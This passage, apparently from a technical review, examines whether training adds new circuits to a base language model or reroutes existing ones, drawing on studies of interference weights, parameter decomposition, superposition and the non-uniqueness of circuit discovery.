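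In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson applied the second definition to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and possible next tokens. There were about 331 million, more than a hundred for each parameter.

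In one example of an interference weight, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It persists because other parts of the model outweigh its effect, so it does little harm.

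The researchers scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness is how far a weight moves the model's predictions. For a weight w that feeds the next token j, it is

½ w² × the average of s² p_j(1 − p_j),

where s is how active the source is and p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. If p_j is close to zero whenever the source is active, as with "utions" after "IN", even a large w scores almost nothing. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative scores.

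Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of virtual weight sizes. Effectiveness distinguished them better. The most effective weights were all helpful, and the best were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Among the less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed together. For the weights from "IN", effectiveness spanned ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between the weights that mattered and those that didn't.

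Turner and colleagues then deleted virtual weights, starting with the least effective. The loss was initially about 3.4. Deleting 70 per cent of the weights raised it by about 0.01, and deleting 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1 per cent, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, damaged the model badly. Most virtual weights are therefore dispensable, but tens of millions are not, and there is no clear boundary in the data between the two groups.

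### The reply that a connection counts if it helps

Neither of these studies is about further training, but they suggest a reply to the second view, that a connection exists only if it helps the model. In the calculation with random directions, the accidental weight of 0.1 does not help, so the base model lacks the connection. Once training raises the weight to 1 and the loss falls, the connection is new. The reply also handles cases where judging by size gives the wrong answer, because it excludes the large weight from "IN" to "utions" and includes small weights that the model relies on.

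This seriously weakens the second view. The claim that everything is already connected to everything sounds dramatic because "connected" suggests a function, and most of the 331 million weights have almost none. However, the reply does not give a clean list of the connections in a base model.

Weights help to different degrees. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, Turner and colleagues found that 48 per cent helped on average, though mostly by negligible amounts. They estimate that keeping 2.4 per cent of the weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total benefit, and keeping 13.6 per cent would preserve 99 per cent. Whether a base model has a particular connection can therefore depend on the percentage chosen, but because a small share of the weights provides most of the benefit, this choice is much less arbitrary than a cut-off on weight size.

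Helpfulness also depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the tiny model on text in which "utions" often follows "IN". The old interference weight now helps, even if training never changes it. The connection is new if we judge the base model on its own training text, but it was there all along if we judge the model on the new text. Both choices are reasonable, and researchers who compare models have to say which one they made. Olah and colleagues mention a related hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a model. If so, the accidental connections would matter a great deal on those inputs.

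Removing weights one at a time can also mislead, because whether a weight helps can depend on which others are present. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a method that learns to rank weights by importance, and kept only the top-ranked weights in the harder toy network. The reduced network reached a lower loss than the full one.

The choice of features also matters, because a connection that looks new between one set of features might be an old one between broader features. Turner and colleagues suspect that their model would need far fewer connections if they described it in different terms, for instance by grouping tokens by language or part of speech. Splitting the weights themselves into parts, as the third view does, is appealing partly because it doesn't start from a list of features.

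One weight can serve two connections. Olah and colleagues describe two features that a network must double. If the network represents them as opposite directions along a single dimension, one weight of 2 doubles both. Suppose the base model represents only the first feature, and training then adds the second in the opposite direction. The model can now double the second feature, which it couldn't do before, using a weight that never changed. Testing whether the weight helps does not tell us whether to call the second doubling new, because the weight was already helping to double the first feature.

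### Selection alone can yield any function

Some theorems about random networks give an extreme case of the second view. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a large enough network with random weights contains, with high probability, a smaller network that approximates any given target network with bounded weights. Pruning, which deletes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged, is enough to find it. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Payeur and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for training that changes only the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input.

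If choosing among existing connections always counts as rerouting, then rerouting can produce any function and no circuit ever has to be new. Most people would take this as a sign that the definition is flawed.

One answer is that the random network has to be enormous, which is true of only some of these results. Pensia, Rajput and colleagues (2020) report in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* that the construction by Malach and colleagues needs a random network wider than the target by a factor on the order of d⁴l², where d is the target's width and l its depth. For a width of 1,000 and a depth of 10, that factor is about 10¹⁴ before constants.

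Pensia and colleagues needed only a factor on the order of log(dl), about 9 for the same target if constants are ignored, and twice the depth. They build each target weight as a sum of several random weights. Twenty random numbers have over a million subsets, so some subset very probably adds up to almost exactly the right value, and pruning deletes the other weights.

Learning only the biases appears to require a much larger network. A sufficiently negative bias keeps a neuron silent on every input in a bounded range, so biases can switch off unwanted neurons. But they cannot change the weights of the remaining neurons, so the random network must already contain a close match for each neuron it needs. If a neuron has ten input weights and random weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the chance that all ten land within 0.05 of their targets is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. In one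 example from Williams and colleagues, their bound is about 8 × 10¹² neurons, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has fewer than half a million MLP neurons. The bound is a size that the proof guarantees is enough, so smaller networks may also work, but it gives no reason to think that a real base model already contains every possible circuit.

The pruning result needs a different answer. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that, for a broad class of tasks, a network that computes m′ output features needs parameters totaling at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. The class includes rewiring tasks, in which each input feature must switch on its own designated output feature. They assume nothing about the network's structure except that one fixed architecture can perform every task in the class, with its parameters determining which task it performs.

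A list of which random weights to delete is a set of parameters in this sense, so the bound applies to it too. In the example with 10,000 stored connections, there are 10,000! ways to pair the inputs with the outputs, and specifying one takes about 118,000 bits. Pruning must supply that information just as ordinary training would. Because the function comes from the choice of which weights to keep, it makes little sense to call the result old merely because every surviving weight existed beforehand. The same reasoning applies to sparse updates, where the choice of which weights to change also carries information.

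The bound also limits how many of a network's faint connections can be functional at once. Adler and Shavit conclude that for these tasks a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, though it can represent exponentially many.

### Functions that a layer computes before anything uses them

A base model may already compute much more than it uses, though it is neither a random network nor one with every function ready. Hänni and colleagues studied how one MLP layer could compute "a and b" for every pair of sparse input features. Each neuron in their construction reads a small random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are present. A later layer detects whether a and b are both present by averaging the neurons that read both. Other pairs sometimes activate the same neurons, but this is rare when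 few features are present, and averaging reduces the error.

The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, but it can still be large. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that for a million features the eighth power of the logarithm in the bound is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. The theorem shows what is possible for very large networks, but gives no practical estimate of the size required.

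Similar averaging makes these conjunctions readable even in an untrained layer. With random weights, a and b push some neurons in the same direction and others in opposite directions. When both features are present, the first group's average output after the ReLU is larger, so subtracting the second group's average from it reveals "a and b". The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons.

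Suppose a base model's layer happens to compute "opposite, and wanted in Spanish" in this way, but no later layer reads it. Training then only has to adjust some later weights to read the right combination of neurons. The neurons that compute the conjunction were already in the base model, but they had no effect on the behaviour until training added the read-off. A researcher who can decode the conjunction from the base model's activations has shown that training did not need to build it, but not that the base model had the circuit.

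### Whether trained networks compute in superposition at all

These constructions show what weights could implement, but gradient descent may find different solutions. If trained networks gave each function its own neurons, researchers could list a network's functions.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs. A network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50 would have an average squared error of 0.083 per input when that input is present. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

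Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to an unintended feature of the task. The original network sent its inputs through random, slightly overlapping directions and added them to its output. They showed that this amounts to training a simpler network to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs because of the overlaps. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. When they fine-tuned a network trained with M on the task without it, the error immediately rose to that of the half-ignoring solution. The trained neurons also read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional space determined by M.

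The explanation is incomplete because a hand-built network based on M alone reproduced the pattern of errors but not the full gain. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, removing M was a direct test of the original interpretation, and the result contradicted it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a version of the task that does seem to produce computation in superposition. They removed the source of M and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which gives large errors much more weight. With squared error, the network again learned only half the functions. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the solution that learns only half had a loss 28 times as high. Because the functions share neurons,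 the trained network's outputs are only about 81 per cent of what they should be.

Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. To check that the choice of neurons identifies the feature, the researchers put one feature's activation values on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output was the feature whose neurons they had used.

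The two solutions suit different views. Under squared error, the network either computes the ReLU of input 73 or doesn't, and if further training added that function, it would be new by any standard. Under the fourth-power loss, a new function would have to use neurons that already serve ten or more others, which fits the view that only differences of degree remain. But even there, the input weights fell into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02, with a clear gap between them. A network in superposition can therefore still have a definite list of the neurons that serve each feature.

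A network trained by Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, has no such lists. Its task was to compute "a and b" for every pair of 100 inputs, and in the solution it learned, every neuron contributes to every output. For any given pair, the neurons fall into four classes according to whether each input has a small positive weight (0.1, say) or a larger negative one (−0.25). Ignoring the other inputs, and with a bias of 0.05, their outputs are:

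| a | b | Both positive | Only a positive | Only b positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 1 in the last row and 0 in the others, which is "a and b". Other combinations of the four columns give "a or b" or any other function of the two inputs. Training could therefore teach this network a new function by changing only how the next layer combines the neurons. The network spread its computations across neurons in this way even when it had enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own, but only if few inputs were active at once.

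Language models have many layers and are trained on a different loss from any of these networks, so it is unclear which solution they resemble. Shi and colleagues draw no general rule from the comparison. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim largely understand how their network works, and they plan to use it to check whether methods that split a network's weights into parts recover the right answer.

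## The view that decomposing the weights gives a definite answer

The calculation with random directions gives 100 million virtual weights, nearly all of them accidental. But the matrix is also a sum of just 10,000 outer products, one for each stored connection. On the third view, terms like these are the network's mechanisms. Superposition makes them hard to find because they overlap in the same matrix, but each one is either in the sum or not. A researcher who could recover the terms of a base model and its trained successor could check whether the successor has any that the base model lacked.

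There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer one. Parameter decomposition chooses between them based on which parts the network needs on which inputs.

### Requirements for a good split

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for the parameter components:

1. They add up to the network's actual weights. (A leftover term makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.)
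2. On any one input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
3. On that input, the output stays the same if researchers remove any of the others, wholly or partly and in any combination.
4. Each is as simple as possible.

Each parameter component in this work is an outer product u vᵀ inside one weight matrix, with a read direction v and a write direction u. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The researchers also devised a way to group components into larger units, but seldom used it because most components made sense on their own.

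The third requirement rules out spurious splits. Suppose a matrix contains one mechanism, g fᵀ, which reads feature f and writes feature g. We could split it into three parts: a g fᵀ labeled necessary for legal texts, another g fᵀ labeled necessary for recipes, and a −g fᵀ labeled necessary for nothing. The three add up to the right matrix, and on any legal text or recipe, the one necessary part gives the right output by itself. But if we remove only the −g fᵀ on a legal text, the output doubles because the recipe part is still there. The split therefore fails the requirement, which the single g fᵀ meets.

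Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as one parameter component. Limiting each component to an outer product is not enough, since two outer products that share a read or write direction add up to another outer product. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a component is needed. Up to a constant, the penalty for a component that the network fully needs on n tokens is n log₂(1 + n). One component needed on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of about 9,970, while two components, each needed on a different 500 tokens, have a combined penalty of about 8,970. The penalty is therefore lower when two mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs are kept in separate components.

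### From toy networks to a small language model

Braun and colleagues, who trained the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs described earlier, introduced the first version in January 2025. In their attribution-based method, every parameter component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. The method used gradients to estimate which components mattered on each input and kept a fixed number, which the user had to choose in advance. Even in toy networks, only a narrow range of settings recovered the known mechanisms.

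*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to outer products, which are far smaller, and replaced the gradient estimates with a trained function that gives each parameter component a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the output stays the same. A component with an importance of 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be scaled down by any amount. A penalty on g pushes the function to assign low importance to as many components as possible.

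This version recovered the expected mechanisms in all the toy networks the researchers tried. One of them, Braun and colleagues' network, is now a less convincing test because Bhagat and colleagues later traced its advantage to an unintended feature of the task.

Random removals rarely find the most damaging combination. The adversarial version, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026, also searches for that combination and trains against it. They applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embedding table. They split its 24 weight matrices into up to 38,912 parameter components. About 10,000 had noticeable importance, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

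The next table shows how well the parts reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its original pretraining that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What the researchers kept | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100 per cent |
| All the parameter components, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82 per cent |
| The necessary ones whole, the others shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27 per cent |
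| Only the necessary ones | 2.94 | 12 per cent |

The bottom row matters most for comparing models. Supervised fine-tuning or RL may change a model less than the last 88 per cent of pretraining did, so the change could easily be in the part the decomposition leaves out.

The model also fails the third requirement under a thorough search. The researchers measured the change in output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. It was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for the worst removals and 40 after 320 steps. A model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens would score at most about 11. Removing supposedly unnecessary parts can therefore wreck the output, although the combinations that do so may be rare.

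The results on feature splitting are better. Methods that build a dictionary of features from activations tend to divide a broad feature into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. That would be a serious problem here, since a "new" feature might be half of an old one. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave such methods larger dictionaries, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. But when they varied the number of available parameter components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

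The same component can also act in several attention heads. One head in the model's second layer directs about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, and other heads also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a pair of parameter components, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, which determine what each token's query is matched against. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had relied on them. The same query component, paired with a different key component, makes most of the heads attend to punctuation and line breaks. Training could change one of these computations without changing the other, and a list of important heads might be the same before and after.

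To test whether they understood a part well enough to change it, the researchers edited one that is active when the model starts an emoticon. They added the direction for the letter "o" to the part's output, and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A LoRA trained on only ten examples had smaller side effects than the edit on nearby text, though not on text in general, and one trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects on both. The researchers call the example cherry-picked. The edit shows that the part has roughly the function they assigned to it, in a case where few parts were involved.

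### Matching the parts of two models

Suppose researchers decompose a base model and its trained successor and pair each parameter component with its closest counterpart. A natural measure of closeness between u vᵀ and u′v′ᵀ is

similarity = cos(u, u′) × cos(v, v′),

which is 1 if they differ only in size and about 1/d for two unrelated ones in d dimensions. If a part of the trained model has a close partner, training at most resized it or put it to use on other inputs, which is rerouting. If it has no partner, it is new.

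Decomposing the weights gives a definite answer in the case that caused trouble for virtual weights. Training raised the weight between features i and j from 0.1 to 1 by adding 0.9 g_j f_iᵀ to the matrix. The original 0.1 was an interference weight, since none of the 10,000 stored connections reads f_i and writes g_j. The connection is therefore new, and it would also be new if the interference weight had been −0.1.

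The rule about removing parts in any combination also helps distinguish new mechanisms from existing ones. Suppose a second mechanism in the base model cancels the effect of a first, and training weakens the second. Removing both from the base model doesn't change its output, so a search for a sufficient circuit could omit them, and the trained model would seem to have gained the first. But removing only one of them does change the output, so under the stricter rule the base model needs both, and training uncovered a mechanism that was already there.

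Matching components still requires a cut-off. Feature i already had its own stored connection, g_i f_iᵀ. Adding 0.9 g_j f_iᵀ to it gives (g_i + 0.9 g_j) f_iᵀ, which is again a single outer product. If both outputs always matter together, the simplest decomposition keeps this as one parameter component. Its similarity to the old one is 1/√1.81, or 0.74, which may or may not count as a match depending on the cut-off. If only one of the outputs matters on some inputs, the penalty on frequent use favours separating them, and the added part then matches no old component.

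Matching can also miss a new ability. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs in some decompositions that one part did two unrelated jobs, one when the activation along its read direction was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. In the earlier example of one weight that doubles two opposite features, the base model would already have the part that doubles the second feature before it represented that feature.

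No one seems to have published such a comparison for a fine-tuned model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) suggest it as future work in *Weights Read and Write Features*, where they call it "parameter diffing".

The closest experiment fine-tunes a model that has already been decomposed. In *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition* (2026), Bushnaq took the decomposed 67-million-parameter model and trained only the sizes of selected parameter components, so training could amplify, suppress or invert existing components but not add new ones. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training a single number, the size of the component most specific to German, was enough, and the best solutions reversed its sign. This took about 4 tokens of German text, compared with 32 for LoRAs, although Bushnaq points out that the decomposition had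 already used plenty of German. The model's French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but its Italian got worse, and closer inspection showed that the component was not purely German.

This is rerouting by construction. If resizing old parts could reproduce everything an ordinary training run achieves, the run would not have needed a new circuit. But removing an ability is an easy case, and Bushnaq says a model trained this way can't really learn anything new.

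The post also sketches a version that could learn new circuits. It would let training change chosen parts, but only along the read and write directions of other chosen parts, so developers could specify which parts to wire together. A new circuit in this sense is new wiring between old parts, which is a different standard from having an unmatched part.

Whether two parameter components are connected is also a matter of degree. If a component in layer 10 writes along u and one in layer 20 reads along v, the strength of their connection depends on u · v. Suppose this starts at 0.01 and training turns u by 17 degrees towards v. The layer-10 component still has a similarity of 0.96 to its old self, so most people would call it the same component, but u · v has risen to 0.30. A definite list of components therefore does not give a definite list of connections between them. People can still disagree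 about which faint connections count, though there are fewer components to consider.

### The shifted elephant

The directions that circuits read can shift too. Bushnaq and Newgas discussed this in an exchange that began with a post by Bushnaq, who imagined a model with features for 1,000 animals packed into 50 dimensions, one for each of 50 attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is then a particular mixture of attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction, for example to look up a fact about elephants, and others read the size direction, which also applies to houses. No single dictionary of features suits both kinds of circuit. The activation is the sum of the animals present and also a sum of attributes, so a dictionary that includes both counts everything twice. Bushnaq suggested decomposing the weights first and inferring the features from what the circuits read and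 write.

Newgas replied that "elephant" is not a basic concept in such a model, and used an example to show why this matters. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble, and the model stores this as one more attribute. An old circuit for "afraid of mice" still checks for grey, big, mammal and so on, because the new training data never mentioned animals' fears. Circuits that form during fine-tuning check for the same mixture plus "high-scoring in Scrabble". A tool that labelled the old mixture "elephant" will have difficulty describing the fine-tuned model.

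Bushnaq accepted that this was something to watch for, but argued that it can happen in any model. Fine-tuning might add features that lie too close to the elephant direction, and the model could reduce the interference by moving that direction slightly. A circuit learned afterwards would read the new direction while the old circuit still read the old one. Bushnaq thinks a good tool should show two circuits that read related but distinct features, and that it can do so if it is precise enough to detect the difference between the two directions.

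This answer defends the list of parts well, because the list has an entry for each circuit. It is less helpful for deciding whether the later circuit reads an old feature. If the old elephant direction is an equal mixture of 50 attributes and training adds a fifty-first of the same size, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is √(50/51), or 0.99. Whether the new circuit reads an old feature or a new one then depends on whether 0.99 is rounded to 1.

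### What the verdict depends on

A gap of 0.01 is informative only if two decompositions of the same network differ by less than that. Researchers would first have to decompose the base model twice, from different random starts, and count the unmatched parts. Unmatched parts in the trained model would be evidence that training had added something only if there were more of them than in that baseline. The steady count of 6,500 to 7,000 parts is encouraging, but the parts themselves could still differ between decompositions.

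The choice of text also matters. Bushnaq and colleagues used a subset of the Pile, a large public text collection, and their method finds what the model needs on that text. A mechanism that the base model needs only in chat format might end up in the leftover term. If researchers then decomposed the trained model on chat text, the mechanism would have no counterpart in the base model's decomposition and would look new, much as cue-following did when Gupta and colleagues' models were compared in only one format. Using the same mixture of text for both models avoids this, but the split would still depend on the proportions researchers chose, because of the penalty on frequent use.

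In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the parts of a network that process selected inputs and use one large catch-all for everything else. Extracting the part of a four-layer transformer that handles CSS, the language that styles web pages, took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the published full decomposition. They describe the circuits they recovered as reproducible. A reduction on that scale would make it far easier to decompose two models, but a comparison would cover only the selected inputs.

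Another choice is how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description. The method keeps a part on a given input only if the part improves the output enough to justify a longer description. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that importance is continuous, and that we will drop more weakly acting parts the more we care about brevity. Suppose a base model solves one problem in six with a weak mechanism, and training makes the mechanism ten times stronger. If the penalty for each part is high, the base model's description omits the mechanism and the trained model's includes it, so it counts as new. If the penalty is low, both descriptions include it. One possible way round this is to ask how much extra description the trained model needs once we have the base model's.

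Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they lack a principled measure of how simple a part is. Their method shortens the description of the weights that the model uses, which is only a proxy for the description of the computation. Different proxies could lead to different parts, and Cao and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of method makes a large difference. In Cao and colleagues' method, each part of a weight matrix switches on together with one feature of the activations. They drop the adversarial version's training terms for removing parts independently because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests.

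Cao and colleagues compared their method with the adversarial method on one weight matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. With the adversarial method's parts, the language model was right 37 per cent of the time for GPT-2 small, 20 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent for Qwen-3-8B. With the parts from Cao and colleagues' method, it was right 68, 62 and 57 per cent of the time. They also removed parts chosen for their effect on one feature of Qwen, and the adversarial method's parts affected that feature no more selectively than randomly chosen ones did. Cao and colleagues chose the setting in which they ran the adversarial method, so its developers might get better results from it. Even so, the evidence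 that it finds meaningful parts comes mainly from a model more than a hundred times smaller than Qwen-3-8B.

Apart from these practical doubts, it is unclear whether there is a correct list to find. Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet all four requirements strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one must first accept "that such mechanisms can be said to exist in non-toy networks". They assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts. They also don't want perfect robustness to removals, because a thorough enough search can exploit the interference in unused circuits to change the output. In their view those circuits are slightly involved, and leaving them out sacrifices a little accuracy for a much shorter description. This partly concedes the view that only differences of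 degree exist. They can still claim that one short description is much better than its rivals, and researchers could test that by checking whether different methods and random starts arrive at the same one.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Developers can also train a network whose parts are easier to separate, instead of splitting a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the network to find the part responsible for each of several simple tasks. The remaining neurons often corresponded to natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them.

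In such a network, the weight between two units can be exactly 0, so researchers can see whether the base model lacked a direct connection. What they can conclude depends on how later training is allowed to change the weights. If it keeps every zero fixed, it cannot add connections, so all learning is rerouting by definition. If it lets every weight change, most of the zeros will disappear and researchers will lose the advantage of having them. The question of whether a circuit is new or rerouted stays meaningful only if training can change which weights are non-zero but cannot increase how many there are.

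Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights make a model of a given size less capable, and they had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. An ordinary dense model might learn the same task by a different route, so a new connection in a sparse network would not show that a dense model had needed it too. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results on using sparse networks to explain existing dense ones. Comparing base and trained dense models this way would require those explanations to work for both.

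## Whether a behaviour has a single circuit to compare

Comparing the heads, edges or parameter components of a base model and its trained successor works best if each model has one correct description. If the base model has several equally good descriptions, two searches can return different ones, and a researcher might mistake the difference for an effect of training.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

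Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

An explanation of such a network consists of an algorithm, here a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR, and a location for it. Researchers can start with the location by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then working out which gate each neuron computes. Or they can start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, they patch an intermediate value in both the algorithm and the network and check whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues accepted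 only perfect scores on these tests, and still found several answers at every step:

| What might be unique | What they found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits that made no errors |
| The reading of a given circuit | 535.8 readings per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms they tried matched perfectly |
| The location of an algorithm | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together |

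In another XOR network from the same study, one circuit has two readings that both fit all the activations. One neuron in the second hidden layer has a low value if both inputs are 1, a middle value if both are 0, and a high value if they differ. If we put the cut-off between middle and high, this neuron computes XOR and the output neuron copies it. If we put the cut-off between low and middle, this neuron computes "not both", and the output neuron must instead reverse the answer from the neighbouring neuron, which detects that the inputs are equal.

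However, the counts overstate the variety. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of this circuit, but some differ only in the names of gates that give the same output for every input. For example, "either 'not both' or 'neither'" is the same as "not both". Merging such duplicates leaves six readings, so the circuit still has no unique explanation.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, but only up to four gates.

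### Evidence from language models

These networks are so small that the problem might not occur in language models. The two trends would have opposite effects there, since a language model is much larger but also has far more tasks to do. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1, but the part they searched was again tiny.

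Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, provide stronger evidence from GPT-2. Their main task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, and both always preferred the right name. They shared 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would. Even without the penalty, 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point found circuits with only 20 edges common to all of them.

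Chen and colleagues explain this through superposition. Each edge contributes a small vector to the result, and there are so many subsets of edges that many of them add up to nearly the same total. All of these subsets give the right answer as long as it wins by some margin. Pensia and colleagues' result on pruning random networks uses a similar argument about sums of subsets.

It is less clear that GPT-2 has two independent mechanisms for the task. When Chen and colleagues kept only the edges outside the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance, although 93 per cent of the second circuit remained. A core of 11 edges shared by the circuits scored over 90 per cent by itself, and removing three of them from the circuits reduced average accuracy to 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues answer that these three edges are dispensable if the prompts are split by the order in which the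 names appear, since they found good circuits without them for each order. Two circuits can therefore differ in almost all their edges and still get much of their accuracy from the few they share.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested smaller sets of neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The prompts were two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the values they have when the model answers only the first step, which usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own.

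Such alternatives existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of 13 where its preference was strong. This is a small pilot, and Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. If the pattern holds, it could mislead people who compare models, because training often makes a model more confident. A base model might have several interchangeable sets of neurons and its successor only one, even if training had only strengthened the preference for the right answer.

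### The resampling control

Suppose a search picks one of the XOR network's 85 perfect circuits at random. A second such search of the same network would return a different circuit 84 times out of 85. If someone fine-tuned the network between the searches, the new circuit would look like a product of the fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning had changed nothing.

If a behaviour has several valid circuits, it is harder to show that a circuit is new than that an old mechanism survives. Researchers can show survival with just one base-model circuit that still works in the trained model, as Prakash and colleagues' 72 heads did. To show that a circuit is new, they have to rule out every valid circuit in the base model, including those their search did not return. Separate searches of the two models, like those Wang and colleagues used to track edges, can't do this alone.

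At a minimum, researchers need to know how much two searches of the same model differ. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for three standard tasks in GPT-2 small, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and its instruction-tuned version. They made 100 datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits (the number of edges in both divided by the number in either) was 0.561. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure is above 0.8.

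The same procedure gives a control for comparing models:

1. Search the base model on many resampled datasets and average the overlap between the circuits.
2. Do the same for the trained model.
3. Measure the overlap between the base model's circuits and the trained model's, using different resampled datasets for the two models.
4. Conclude that the circuit changed only if the overlap between models is clearly lower than the overlap within each.

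Two searches of a single model, with an overlap of 0.56, share only 72 per cent of their edges if the circuits are of equal size. On the same assumption, an overlap of 0.50 between the two models means that their circuits share 67 per cent. Training would then account for about 5 edges in 100, and perhaps none, rather than the third of the circuit that the second figure might suggest on its own. Step 3 needs different datasets because circuits found on the same examples would share sampling noise, which would make the models look too similar for a fair comparison with the control.

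Some of this instability comes from the search method and some from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026) substantially reduced the variation between resampled datasets with a better search method. They attribute the variation between differently worded prompts to the model, because different templates tend to activate different circuits. This is another reason to use the same mixture of text for both models.

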